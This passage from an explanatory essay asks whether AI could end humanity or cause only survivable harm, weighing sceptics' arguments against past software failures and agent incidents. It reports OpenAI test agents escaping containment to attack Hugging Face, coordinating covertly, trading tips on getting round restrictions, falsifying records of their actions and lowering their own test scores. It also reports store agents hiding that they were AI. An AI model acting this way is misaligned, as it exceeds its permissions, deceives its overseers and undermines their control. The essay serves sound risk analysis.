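# Could an AI System End Humanity, or Only Do Severe but Survivable Harm?

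## What would count as the end of humanity

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the worst it could do. Some think a computer program can do great damage in places but cannot end the human species. Others think a capable enough AI could end it by killing people directly, by first taking control of human societies, or by making human wars and mistakes worse.

The best-known public version of the more alarming view is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence, as given in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority"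 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That was the entire statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). It gives no mechanism, date or probability. The comparison also blurs the meaning of "extinction", because the other disasters would probably leave survivors. A nuclear war looks unlikely to cause extinction directly, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the academic literature, *Extinction of the human species* (2025).

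Much of the dispute comes from this kind of ambiguity, and two people who seem to disagree can both be right. One says that AI will not end humanity, and may mean that some people would survive whatever happens. The other says that it might, and may be thinking of a world where people survive but no longer decide anything.

### Four outcomes

*Extinction* means the death of every human. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use the word the same way in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and point out that even a disaster that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives.

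A *global catastrophe* is harm on a world scale that leaves survivors. The threshold is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal that sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at the death of 10% of the world's population, now about 820 million people. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a forecasting tournament, organised by the institute, that asked about the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet that standard. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the people then alive, but over decades.

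*Unrecoverable collapse* is the permanent loss of the capacity for civilization, although some people survive. *Permanent disempowerment* is the lasting loss of humanity's influence over its own future, although people may live on, even comfortably. These two outcomes and extinction are called *existential catastrophes*. *Existential risks*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the category as "global, terminal risks", and "terminal" is the important word. According to a page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, people usually use "the end of the world" to mean a breakdown of civilization, which is existential only if it is both global and irreversible.

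### Ninety per cent of people die

Take a cause that kills nine people in ten. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) put the world's population at a projected 8.2 billion in July 2026, and the number left alive follows from one line:

survivors = population × (1 − share killed)

| Share killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.38 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
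| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999999% | fewer than one |

Each nine added to the death rate, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten. The rate must reach ten nines (99.99999999%) before the calculation leaves less than one person, so a cause can be deadlier than anything in history and still fall far short of causing extinction.

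The share of people killed is the share the cause reaches multiplied by the share of those it kills. If one person in ten thousand lives somewhere the cause doesn't reach, 820,000 people survive even if it kills everyone else. This is why most discussions of extinction turn to remote places. But a cause that searched for survivors would reach more people as it went on. Astral Codex Ten suggests this as a possible reason why the tournament's participants gave AI the highest extinction risk of all the dangers they considered.

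The formula only counts people at one moment, though, and hunger or disease may kill many of the survivors later. ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore describes an extinction-level event as one that kills virtually everyone and leaves the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

The ninety-per-cent case leaves 820 million people alive. It is a global catastrophe on any of the definitions above, but it is not extinction. Whether it is also an unrecoverable collapse depends on the centuries that follow. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns. The same death toll could instead be followed by slow rebuilding, and nobody alive just after the event could know which outcome they were in. Greaves makes the same point about a world dictatorship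 that looks permanent. If there is some chance that it will fall, there is the same chance that it was not an existential catastrophe. Even a long wait would not remove the uncertainty, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

How much worse it would be to kill everyone than nearly everyone is a moral question. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. As Practical Ethics' *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) recounts, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the death of everyone prevents all later generations. Most people seem to disagree, at least at first. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put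 the comparison to a British sample, using 80% dead instead of 99%. Among the 213 respondents in the plain version who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the step from 80% to 100% to be larger than the step from none to 80%. That rose to 50% in a group reminded of the long future that survivors might have, and to 77% in a group told that this future would be extremely good. Few people seem to give the difference much weight without a prompt, which may be why talk of AI "wiping out humanity" so easily confuses killing most people with killing everyone.

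### A few thousand survive on islands

Suppose 4,000 people survive, scattered over remote islands, and everyone else, about 99.99995% of the population, is dead. Humanity is not extinct on the strict definition, but it would be under the rules of the forecasting tournament, whose organisers counted any fall of the population below 5,000 as extinction.

For most purposes, the two rules are nearly equivalent. They differ over people in bunkers, on islands and in uncontacted tribes, the groups sceptics rely on to argue that some people would survive. Anyone comparing a forecast with an argument about whether literally everyone could die therefore needs to check which rule the forecasters were given. The strict definition is better for asking whether an AI *could* end the species, because it does not build in the assumption that these survivors are doomed.

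Whether 4,000 islanders could restart the species is a question for biology. If they are too few or live too far apart, humanity will become extinct only when the last of them dies. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has died out. If the islanders do have children but can never rebuild anything like a civilization, the case is an unrecoverable collapse.

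### Everyone lives well under machines that nobody can overrule

In the last case, nobody dies. People have food, medicine and leisure, while AI systems run the economy, the courts and the police, and no vote, strike or order can change what those systems do.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls the economic side of this "relative disempowerment". People keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks until almost all activity serves the operations of AI systems. In "absolute disempowerment", by contrast, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

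*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. The test here is whether people can still reset those goals, and even comfortable people have lost control if they can't. A society that hands its railways, hospitals and tax offices to machines has lost nothing permanent if it can take them back after a bad year.

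*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It becomes a *takeover* when AI systems hold decisive power over human societies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a definition in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so the term covers both reversible and irreversible cases. Disempowerment is permanent only if regaining control is impossible, and even then, according to the same paper, extinction need not follow.

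It is debatable whether losing power while remaining prosperous would be an existential catastrophe for humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia", a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". A pleasant life under machines that don't answer to people might not be bad enough for that list. Kulveit and colleagues would still include it, because humanity loses an enormous potential when it can no longer direct resources to its own ends. Sienicki and Sienicki also include it, but concede that the classification involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. A reader who finds the comfortable life good enough can reject that judgement, but whether an AI could kill everyone is a separate question.

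### What the machines are

An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out, such as the steps of long division. When people say that "an algorithm" cannot end humanity, they often picture a list like this that a programmer wrote and can read.

A *trained AI model* is made less directly. Programmers write a training algorithm that goes through huge amounts of text, images or other data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and slightly adjusts a large set of numbers to bring the next output closer. After many rounds, those numbers are the model. Nobody wrote its rules line by line, and a programmer cannot learn from the training code how the model will respond to a situation that the training never covered.

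An *AI agent* is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a browser, a computer or a bank account. The model produces a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams.

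*Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) illustrates it with a computer racing game. The developers trained an agent to collect as many points as possible, expecting this to make it win. Instead, the agent learned to go round in circles picking up points and never won the race. This involved no hostility, since the agent could simply collect points without winning. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and much of the worry about extinction concerns misaligned superintelligence.

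### Could, would, and how likely

Whether an AI could kill everyone depends on what it would need to do so and whether anything in nature or engineering rules that out. An AI capable of this might or might not do it, depending on its aims and those of the people who use it. The likelihood of extinction depends on both capability and aims, and also on whether anyone builds such a system.

Astral Codex Ten breaks the risk into steps of roughly this sort. Someone builds human-level AI, the AI is misaligned and set on killing everyone, and it succeeds. As a formula:

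P(extinction by this route) = P(built) × P(set on killing, if built) × P(succeeds, if both)

With invented values of one half, one tenth and one fifth, the product is 1%. People who argue that software can do only local harm are in effect setting the last factor to zero, which makes the product zero whatever the other two are. Someone who puts the last factor close to one may still get a small product.

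The steps in the formula are less separate than they look. Astral Codex Ten points out that misaligned systems already exist but are too weak to do much harm. If the middle step is about the first AI *able* to kill everyone, then its success is certain by definition, and the step assumes without argument that an AI could have the means. The formula also leaves out disasters in which no AI aims to kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that these can all result from harmful human use, careless organisations and competition between developers.

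The July 2025 Brookings commentary grants that a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal might fight humans and would probably win, but it ranks the danger well below more urgent problems because it judges general intelligence to be remote. That judgment relies on the view that agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Agents now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, which weakens the commentary's case about likelihood but does not affect its argument that such a system would have the means to win.

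"Possible" is also ambiguous, because it can mean conceivable, plausible or probable. An outcome is *conceivable* if one can describe it without contradiction. It is *plausible* if one can also name a mechanism whose steps fit what people know about the world. It is *probable* if it is more likely than not. A natural pandemic that kills every human being is conceivable, but ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible way for one to be the main cause of extinction. The 2023 statement requires the risk to be more than conceivable, but it can be far from probable, since even a one-in-a-hundred chance of everyone's death could well deserve a place beside pandemics and nuclear war.

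## The argument that software can do only local harm

Many people who doubt that AI could end humanity start from what software is. A program sits on a machine and changes nothing outside it until a connected device or person responds. The *local-harm argument* goes from there to a general limit on the damage:

1. Software acts only through the devices and people connected to it.
2. Those devices and people are scattered and varied, and people can disconnect them.
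3. Every software failure so far was bounded, and people repaired it.
4. So an algorithm can cause trouble in places, even serious trouble, but not extinction.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction from letters, blog posts and interviews by people who each hold parts of it and might not all accept the whole.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues against the view that software can do only local harm. It names the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the science writer Michael Shermer and the economics writer Noah Smith as sceptics. According to the post, such sceptics argue that today's AI systems "are merely computer programs" and that computers are not dangerous in everyday experience. This is an opponent's summary, and one reader replied that Aaronson had asked only how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in particular would kill everyone. Another reader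 made the point about connected devices more carefully. The AI in the post's scenario kills people using robot factories, drones and virus laboratories, so the killing never happens if people keep control of that equipment, however clever the program is.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who works on games and AI, relies more on the past record. Togelius (2023) writes in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* that "there is no credible existential threat from AI", and in a post from earlier that year explains why, using the video game *Elden Ring* as an example. The game runs on millions of machines, can read and write their disks, communicates over the internet and is too complex for anyone to understand entirely, yet nobody expects it to kill everyone. Togelius argues that calling some other program "intelligent" adds nothing until someone names the concrete ability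 that makes it dangerous, and notes that computer viruses have been spreading and altering themselves for decades without anyone seeming to worry much about them. Togelius also imagines the smartest living person thinking ten times faster, with ten times the memory, and sees nothing that would let such a person take over the world.

A few days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote of AI in *Existential Risk?* (2023), "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He said he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he respected some of the signatories, and that he was arranging to talk to people who might explain it. His tone later hardened. *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) describes scenarios in which AI decides to take over as "based less on science than science fiction".

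The most prominent sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. In May 2026 he told Axios that there is "nothing qualitatively different" between earlier technological revolutions and this one (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). At a press event in Seoul that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction because AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception is a problem for the local-harm argument, because an AI would need that skill to get into other people's machines.

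The premise that software can act only through connected devices and people is true, but it limits software less than it seems to. A program that can pay, persuade or deceive someone can bring about anything that person can do, so its lack of a body limits it only where nobody will act for it. The argument therefore depends on the other two premises, that the connected world is too scattered for one program to reach and that people always repair the damage. Both can be checked against past failures.

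### Four failures and an attack

| Case | Spread | Cost | Deaths | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | US share and futures markets | Nearly 1 trillion dollars of share value, for some minutes | None known | Most prices back within about half an hour |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | One firm's orders in 154 stocks | More than 460 million dollars | None known | Faulty trading stopped after about 45 minutes |
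| NotPetya, June 2017 | About 65 countries | About 10 billion dollars | None confirmed | Days to months |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows machines | 5.4 billion dollars for the largest US companies alone | None confirmed | Nearly all machines back within ten days |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | One company's internal systems and four accounts elsewhere | Exposed data and passwords, rebuilt machines | None reported | Attack stopped after about six days |

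The flash crash began when a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a US share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Share indices, which were already down, fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The damage came from several programs reacting to one another faster than people could follow, though no single program was faulty in the ordinary sense.

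Knight Capital was a broker that handled a large part of US share trading. Its staff installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, where obsolete code began to run and sent out millions of unwanted orders. In their first attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then started sending bad orders too. The company survived the week only because outside investors put in about 400 million dollars, and a competitor took it over the following year.

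NotPetya was malicious software that attackers hid in an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Once inside a company's network, it spread by itself and scrambled the data on each machine beyond recovery. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. The rebuilding depended on luck, because the only surviving copy of the data Maersk's network used to identify its users was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

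The CrowdStrike outage was an accident. The security company sent its customers a defective update, and their Windows computers crashed and could not restart properly. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time.

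The 2026 case differs from the others because the software was choosing its own steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and had switched off some of the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. According to OpenAI (2026), the models left the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that the answers to the test might be stored there. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had authorised (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

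Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of the company's internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. Its AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff then rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, and used other AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Staff switched to a freely downloadable model that they ran on their own machines.

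LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He calls them "totally preventable" and blames them on badly designed test environments and poor oversight. He seems right that better containment would have stopped this one. His further claim, that the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, is harder to accept, because OpenAI had asked for solutions to a hacking test and nobody had asked for an attack on another company. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) also describes agents that ran experiments that lowered their own test scores because the results might help the group, and that falsified some records of their own actions.

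It was not the only leak. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier filled a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki with about 18,000 posts, trading answers and tips on getting round restrictions. Researchers found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised messages. They also attributed a May attack on RubyGems, a public store of software packages, to OpenAI's agents. Developers were still failing to prevent such incidents, even if they are preventable.

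### Scattered, but with the same suppliers

These cases count against the premise that connected devices are too scattered and varied for one program to reach. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update each spread through a supplier that many organisations trusted, and crossed borders within hours. Machines in different countries and industries can depend on the same company for updates. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. He also said that persistent swarms could already do "many billions" in damage.

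Differences between computer systems still limited the damage. By Microsoft's estimate, the 8.5 million machines that crashed in 2024 were less than 1% of all Windows computers, and computers running other systems were unaffected. Disconnection also helped, as the server in Ghana shows, although that server was offline by accident.

The premise about repair holds in all five cases, in the sense that matters for human survival. Markets reopened, ships sailed and Hugging Face went back to work. But each recovery depended on something the failure had not affected, whether a pause rule at an exchange, investors with cash, an offline server, technicians who could reach the machines, or a second AI system. Recovery therefore depended on the surroundings as much as on the software, which makes these cases less reassuring about a failure that also disables the people and systems needed for repair.

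Software failures have also killed people. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software, relying on a faulty reading from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. All 346 people on board died. Regulators grounded the model worldwide, and Boeing changed the software. The failure was bounded, but it was recoverable only for the airline industry.

### Amodei's forecast

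On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, using the Hugging Face attack as his example. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes his worry that a more capable swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months with a "persistent botnet", a collection of machines that obey an intruder without their owners' knowledge. The forecast is about what such a swarm could do and gives no probability that anyone or anything will use that capability. Its window runs from March to September 2027, so events have not yet tested it.

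Existing botnets contain a small fraction of the devices on the internet. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的"僵尸网络"到底有多恐怖？* (2026) describes four botnets that American, German and Canadian authorities acted against in March 2026. Together they had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, infected 65,000 devices on its first day and peaked at more than 600,000. Three million devices is 0.1% of three billion, which is a low estimate for the whole internet.

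The security specialists whom Sabin interviewed mostly doubted that a swarm could close that gap. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called taking over the entire internet nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said that a swarm's need for a model and a lot of computing power puts "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" on the attackers. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run once it has spread. If a swarm uses a company's model, the company can monitor that use and cut it off, and attackers who use a freely available model instead have to pay for the computing themselves.

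That limit is real, but it assumes that attackers pay for their computing power. A swarm that had broken into data centres might run on stolen computing power, at least until the owners noticed. The agents in July ran on OpenAI's account and used its computing power in ways OpenAI did not want. Dhamani's objection is stronger because it applies however the swarm gets its computing power. An intruder can reach a large share of the internet through a few common suppliers, but that is still far from all of it.

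Ng argued in a 2025 letter that AI companies have used the supposed dangers of their technology to burden competitors with regulation and excite investors. LeCun, by contrast, told Forlini that warnings of extinction are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Neither view settles whether a swarm could do what Amodei fears.

Amodei wrote of "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage, and added that the scale would keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. A loss of 300 billion dollars would be thirty times the cost of NotPetya, making the event by far the most expensive software disaster in history. It would also be 3% of the 10 trillion dollars that one definition mentioned by ÓhÉigeartaigh sets as the threshold for a global catastrophe. The quoted forecast doesn't mention deaths, so it is a mistake either to cite it as a prediction of doom or to dismiss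 it because nobody would die.

### Worldwide is not the same as lethal to all

The argument is wrong about how many people software can harm, since software has already done damage across dozens of countries in a day. But extinction would also require killing practically everyone the software affected. In the worldwide cases, almost no one affected died, because the software destroyed data, money and working time.

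Software with wide reach could kill people indirectly. Hospitals, water supply, payments and food deliveries depend on networks, so a long outage would cause deaths. A reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* who lives in China, where daily life runs through the internet, imagined losing the connection permanently and thought that large societies would fall apart until people lived by foraging. Such a collapse would be unrecoverable if it lasted, and other readers doubted that the harm would end there, since an AI that was still operating could go on to kill the survivors. But the outage alone would leave people alive. The world had more than 5 billion people in 1990, before the public web existed. Today's economies could not return to the methods of 1990 overnight, and enormous numbers of people might die during the transition, but it is hard to see how losing a network could kill farmers who feed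 themselves.

Software can do harm that isn't local, so this argument fails to show that it cannot cause extinction. Software might still be unable to cause extinction if it has no means of killing nearly everyone it reaches. That depends on weapons, machines and other hazards, so a catalogue of computer failures cannot settle it.

### What a record without extinctions can show

What remains of the argument is an inference from the past. No software failure has ended humanity or come close, so the next one won't either. How much the record supports this depends on what one counts. Suppose that each trial has the same chance *p* of causing extinction, independently of the others. After *n* trials without an extinction, the largest *p* that still gives such a clean record a 5% chance is

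p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| What counts as a trial | n | Largest p not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A year since the first stored-program computer ran, in 1948 | 78 | 3.8% a year |
| An ordinary software failure (invented round number) | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% per failure |
| An incident with OpenAI's agents described by Franzen | 13 | 21% per incident |

These figures show how much the clean record rules out when it is the only evidence, and are not estimates of the risk. The thirteen agent incidents (Hugging Face, the wiki, ten other websites and RubyGems) rule out very little, partly because they are few and partly because they were not independent. The million ordinary failures rule out a great deal, but only for failures of the same kind. A sceptic who cites viruses and spreadsheets is using the middle row, while someone worried about agents will say the bottom row is more relevant.

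The calculation also assumes that people could have observed a record containing a human extinction, but nobody would have survived to observe it. Suppose software has a 1% chance of causing extinction in a century in one world and a 50% chance in another. Anyone looking back in either world would see a history without extinction, so on this reasoning people cannot use the record to tell which world they live in. Philosophers call this blind spot an *anthropic shadow*.

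A commenter in *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on LessWrong, doubts that the anthropic shadow is real. The usual objection uses the example of a prisoner who survives a large firing squad because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed their own death either, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same logic, people who find themselves alive have some evidence that the danger was small. The dispute is unresolved, but at most the shadow makes the clean record worthless as reassurance. It gives no positive reason to think that the risk is high.

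No software disaster has killed a million people, which is better evidence for the sceptic than the absence of extinctions. Even a disaster that killed a hundred million would have left plenty of survivors to record it, so the anthropic shadow barely affects this evidence. The 346 deaths in the Boeing crashes are among the worst tolls that anyone can trace mainly to a software fault, and the world's population is more than 20 million times larger. If software as it has existed so far were anywhere near able to kill everyone, we would expect some failures with death tolls between the hundreds and the billions. The lack of them is strong evidence that this kind of software is not close to having that ability.

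The record of harm from past software is weaker evidence about a new kind of software. Before 1945, no weapon could destroy a city in one blow, and a careful student of the history of weapons would have concluded that no bomb could. Togelius, who finds the danger from AI unbelievable, grants that nuclear weapons are an existential threat. Ng's 2023 letter endorses a related historical argument by the investor Marc Andreessen, that each new technology sets off a moral panic. People once feared, for example, that elevators would cause brain fever. Such examples are a good reason to distrust alarm in itself, but they include only fears that proved false, so they cannot show how often fears prove true.

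Another possible precedent for AI is what has happened when a more capable group met a less capable one. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* takes this approach and notes that humans have killed about 80% of chimpanzees in roughly a century, largely through habitat loss, poaching and disease, without anyone setting out to do so. This record is far more worrying than that of spreadsheets, but it is also an imperfect guide to AI, because humans had hands and needed the land, and chimpanzees have not gone extinct.

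Which past is the better guide depends largely on whether the software can plan. The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, as did NotPetya once its makers had released it, and the CrowdStrike update had no goal. None of them could notice that people were trying to stop it and then change its approach. In 2023 Togelius could say that he knew of no existing AI system that had goals, modified itself and spread over the internet, except in senses that also applied to the video game *Elden Ring*. By July 2026 that was partly out of date. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal across several companies' systems for days, dividing the work and sharing what they found, although neither company's July account describes them rewriting themselves. Hundreds of these agents worked together, which also weakens the thought experiment about one very fast genius.

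These agents were still far from capable of a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published five months before the attack, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The July agents showed some of these abilities in a limited form, but Hugging Face's defenders stopped them. The past record can't show how defenders would fare against software that was much better at all of this, because no such software has existed. NotPetya missed the server in Ghana because the power was out. It had no way to detect that the server existed or wait for the power to return, but a program that could plan might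 have done both.

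## Acting in the physical world without human workers

Many sceptics base their case on the argument that an AI has no body, so it can kill only if a person or a machine does the killing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) agrees that the "powerful AI" he worries about has no physical form, but adds that it could use a computer to direct people, order materials and operate robots or laboratory equipment.

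Software can act in the physical world by paying people, persuading or deceiving them, controlling connected machines, or using authority that firms or armies give it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for paying people and weakest for armies giving software authority.

### Paying people

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers. The 303 tasks listed on 20 February offered a median of $25 per worker and had drawn almost 51,000 applications. A third of the tasks were posted through channels meant for software, though people can use those too. Applicants had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI agent was hiring, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including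 every one that used a software channel.

Completed tasks were much rarer than willing workers. Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 listed no worker. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks at the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and 404 were already marked "cancelled". Almost half of the 779 asked for physical action. Only 72 of the 779 were labelled as posted by an agent or bot, while 676 were labelled as posted by a human. The labels may undercount agents, but much of the hiring in this market for AI employers seems to be done by people.

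Andon Labs, a start-up that studies how AI agents fail, has run a more serious trial. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that the company leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a muralist, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company also gave an agent full operational authority over a café in Stockholm. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that Swedish labour inspectors examined an Andon café and passed it.

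Luna has not made a profit. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on the shop floor. It also lost track of an attendance rule it had written. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts before Andon's staff told Luna to look the rule up. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the legal employer, so the workers' pay doesn't depend on Luna. When two doctors tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised the employee to do so.

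When Fortune's journalists sent dozens of requests at once to Vendo, another Andon agent, it recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the deadline. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) criticised a similar experiment in which suppliers received emails headed "EMERGENCY" asking them to undo an agent's mistakes. Agents like these can hire people, but it is hard to imagine them managing thousands of workers on a long project that someone was trying to stop. More capable agents might manage it, since lacking a body does not cause these mistakes.

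*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, explains why better management would matter. An agent that hires someone gains that person's physical abilities, such as driving and moving objects. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that the worker sees the task but not its purpose. Someone who would never help build a weapon might collect a parcel for $25. The agent still has to pay for each step and check that someone did it, and every worker is a possible witness.

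### Persuading and deceiving people

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that saying so in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". An earlier agent, Claudius, which ran a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. People also fooled Claudius and talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Vendo was harder to fool and rejected an order backed by a forged letter from a hotel. The Luna and Claudius cases show that agents sometimes mislead people about what they are, but keeping up a deception for months is much harder.

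Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, doubts that an AI could take over by persuading people to help it. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), he argues that people trust old friends more than strangers and find face-to-face conversation more convincing than calls or emails, but an AI has no old friends and can't meet anyone in person. It might trick some people into sending money, but Lee argues that a takeover would need accomplices who help for months or years and keep it secret from their families.

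His historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible but could not build one alone. Building it took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use the finished bombs. An AI that invented a weapon would have the same problem, because the people who built the weapon might keep control of it.

Readers commenting on Understanding AI replied that an AI may not need people's loyalty. It could earn money from remote work and use it to hire people, or break into someone's email and blackmail them. One reader noted that people already follow instructions from software. Warehouse workers pack the items the software lists, and drivers follow routes from a map app, so whoever controls the software can move goods and vehicles without persuading anyone.

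Lee answered with a thought experiment in which an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and is asked to build an army that can defeat everyone else. A large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would first need a port and an airport, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a world war.

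This argument is convincing about a secret army, but less so about a plan that needs only a few helpers who don't understand it. Lee himself finds it conceivable that an AI could trick someone into making a virus in an existing laboratory. The argument also doesn't apply to robots that companies build openly because customers want them.

### Connected machines and borrowed authority

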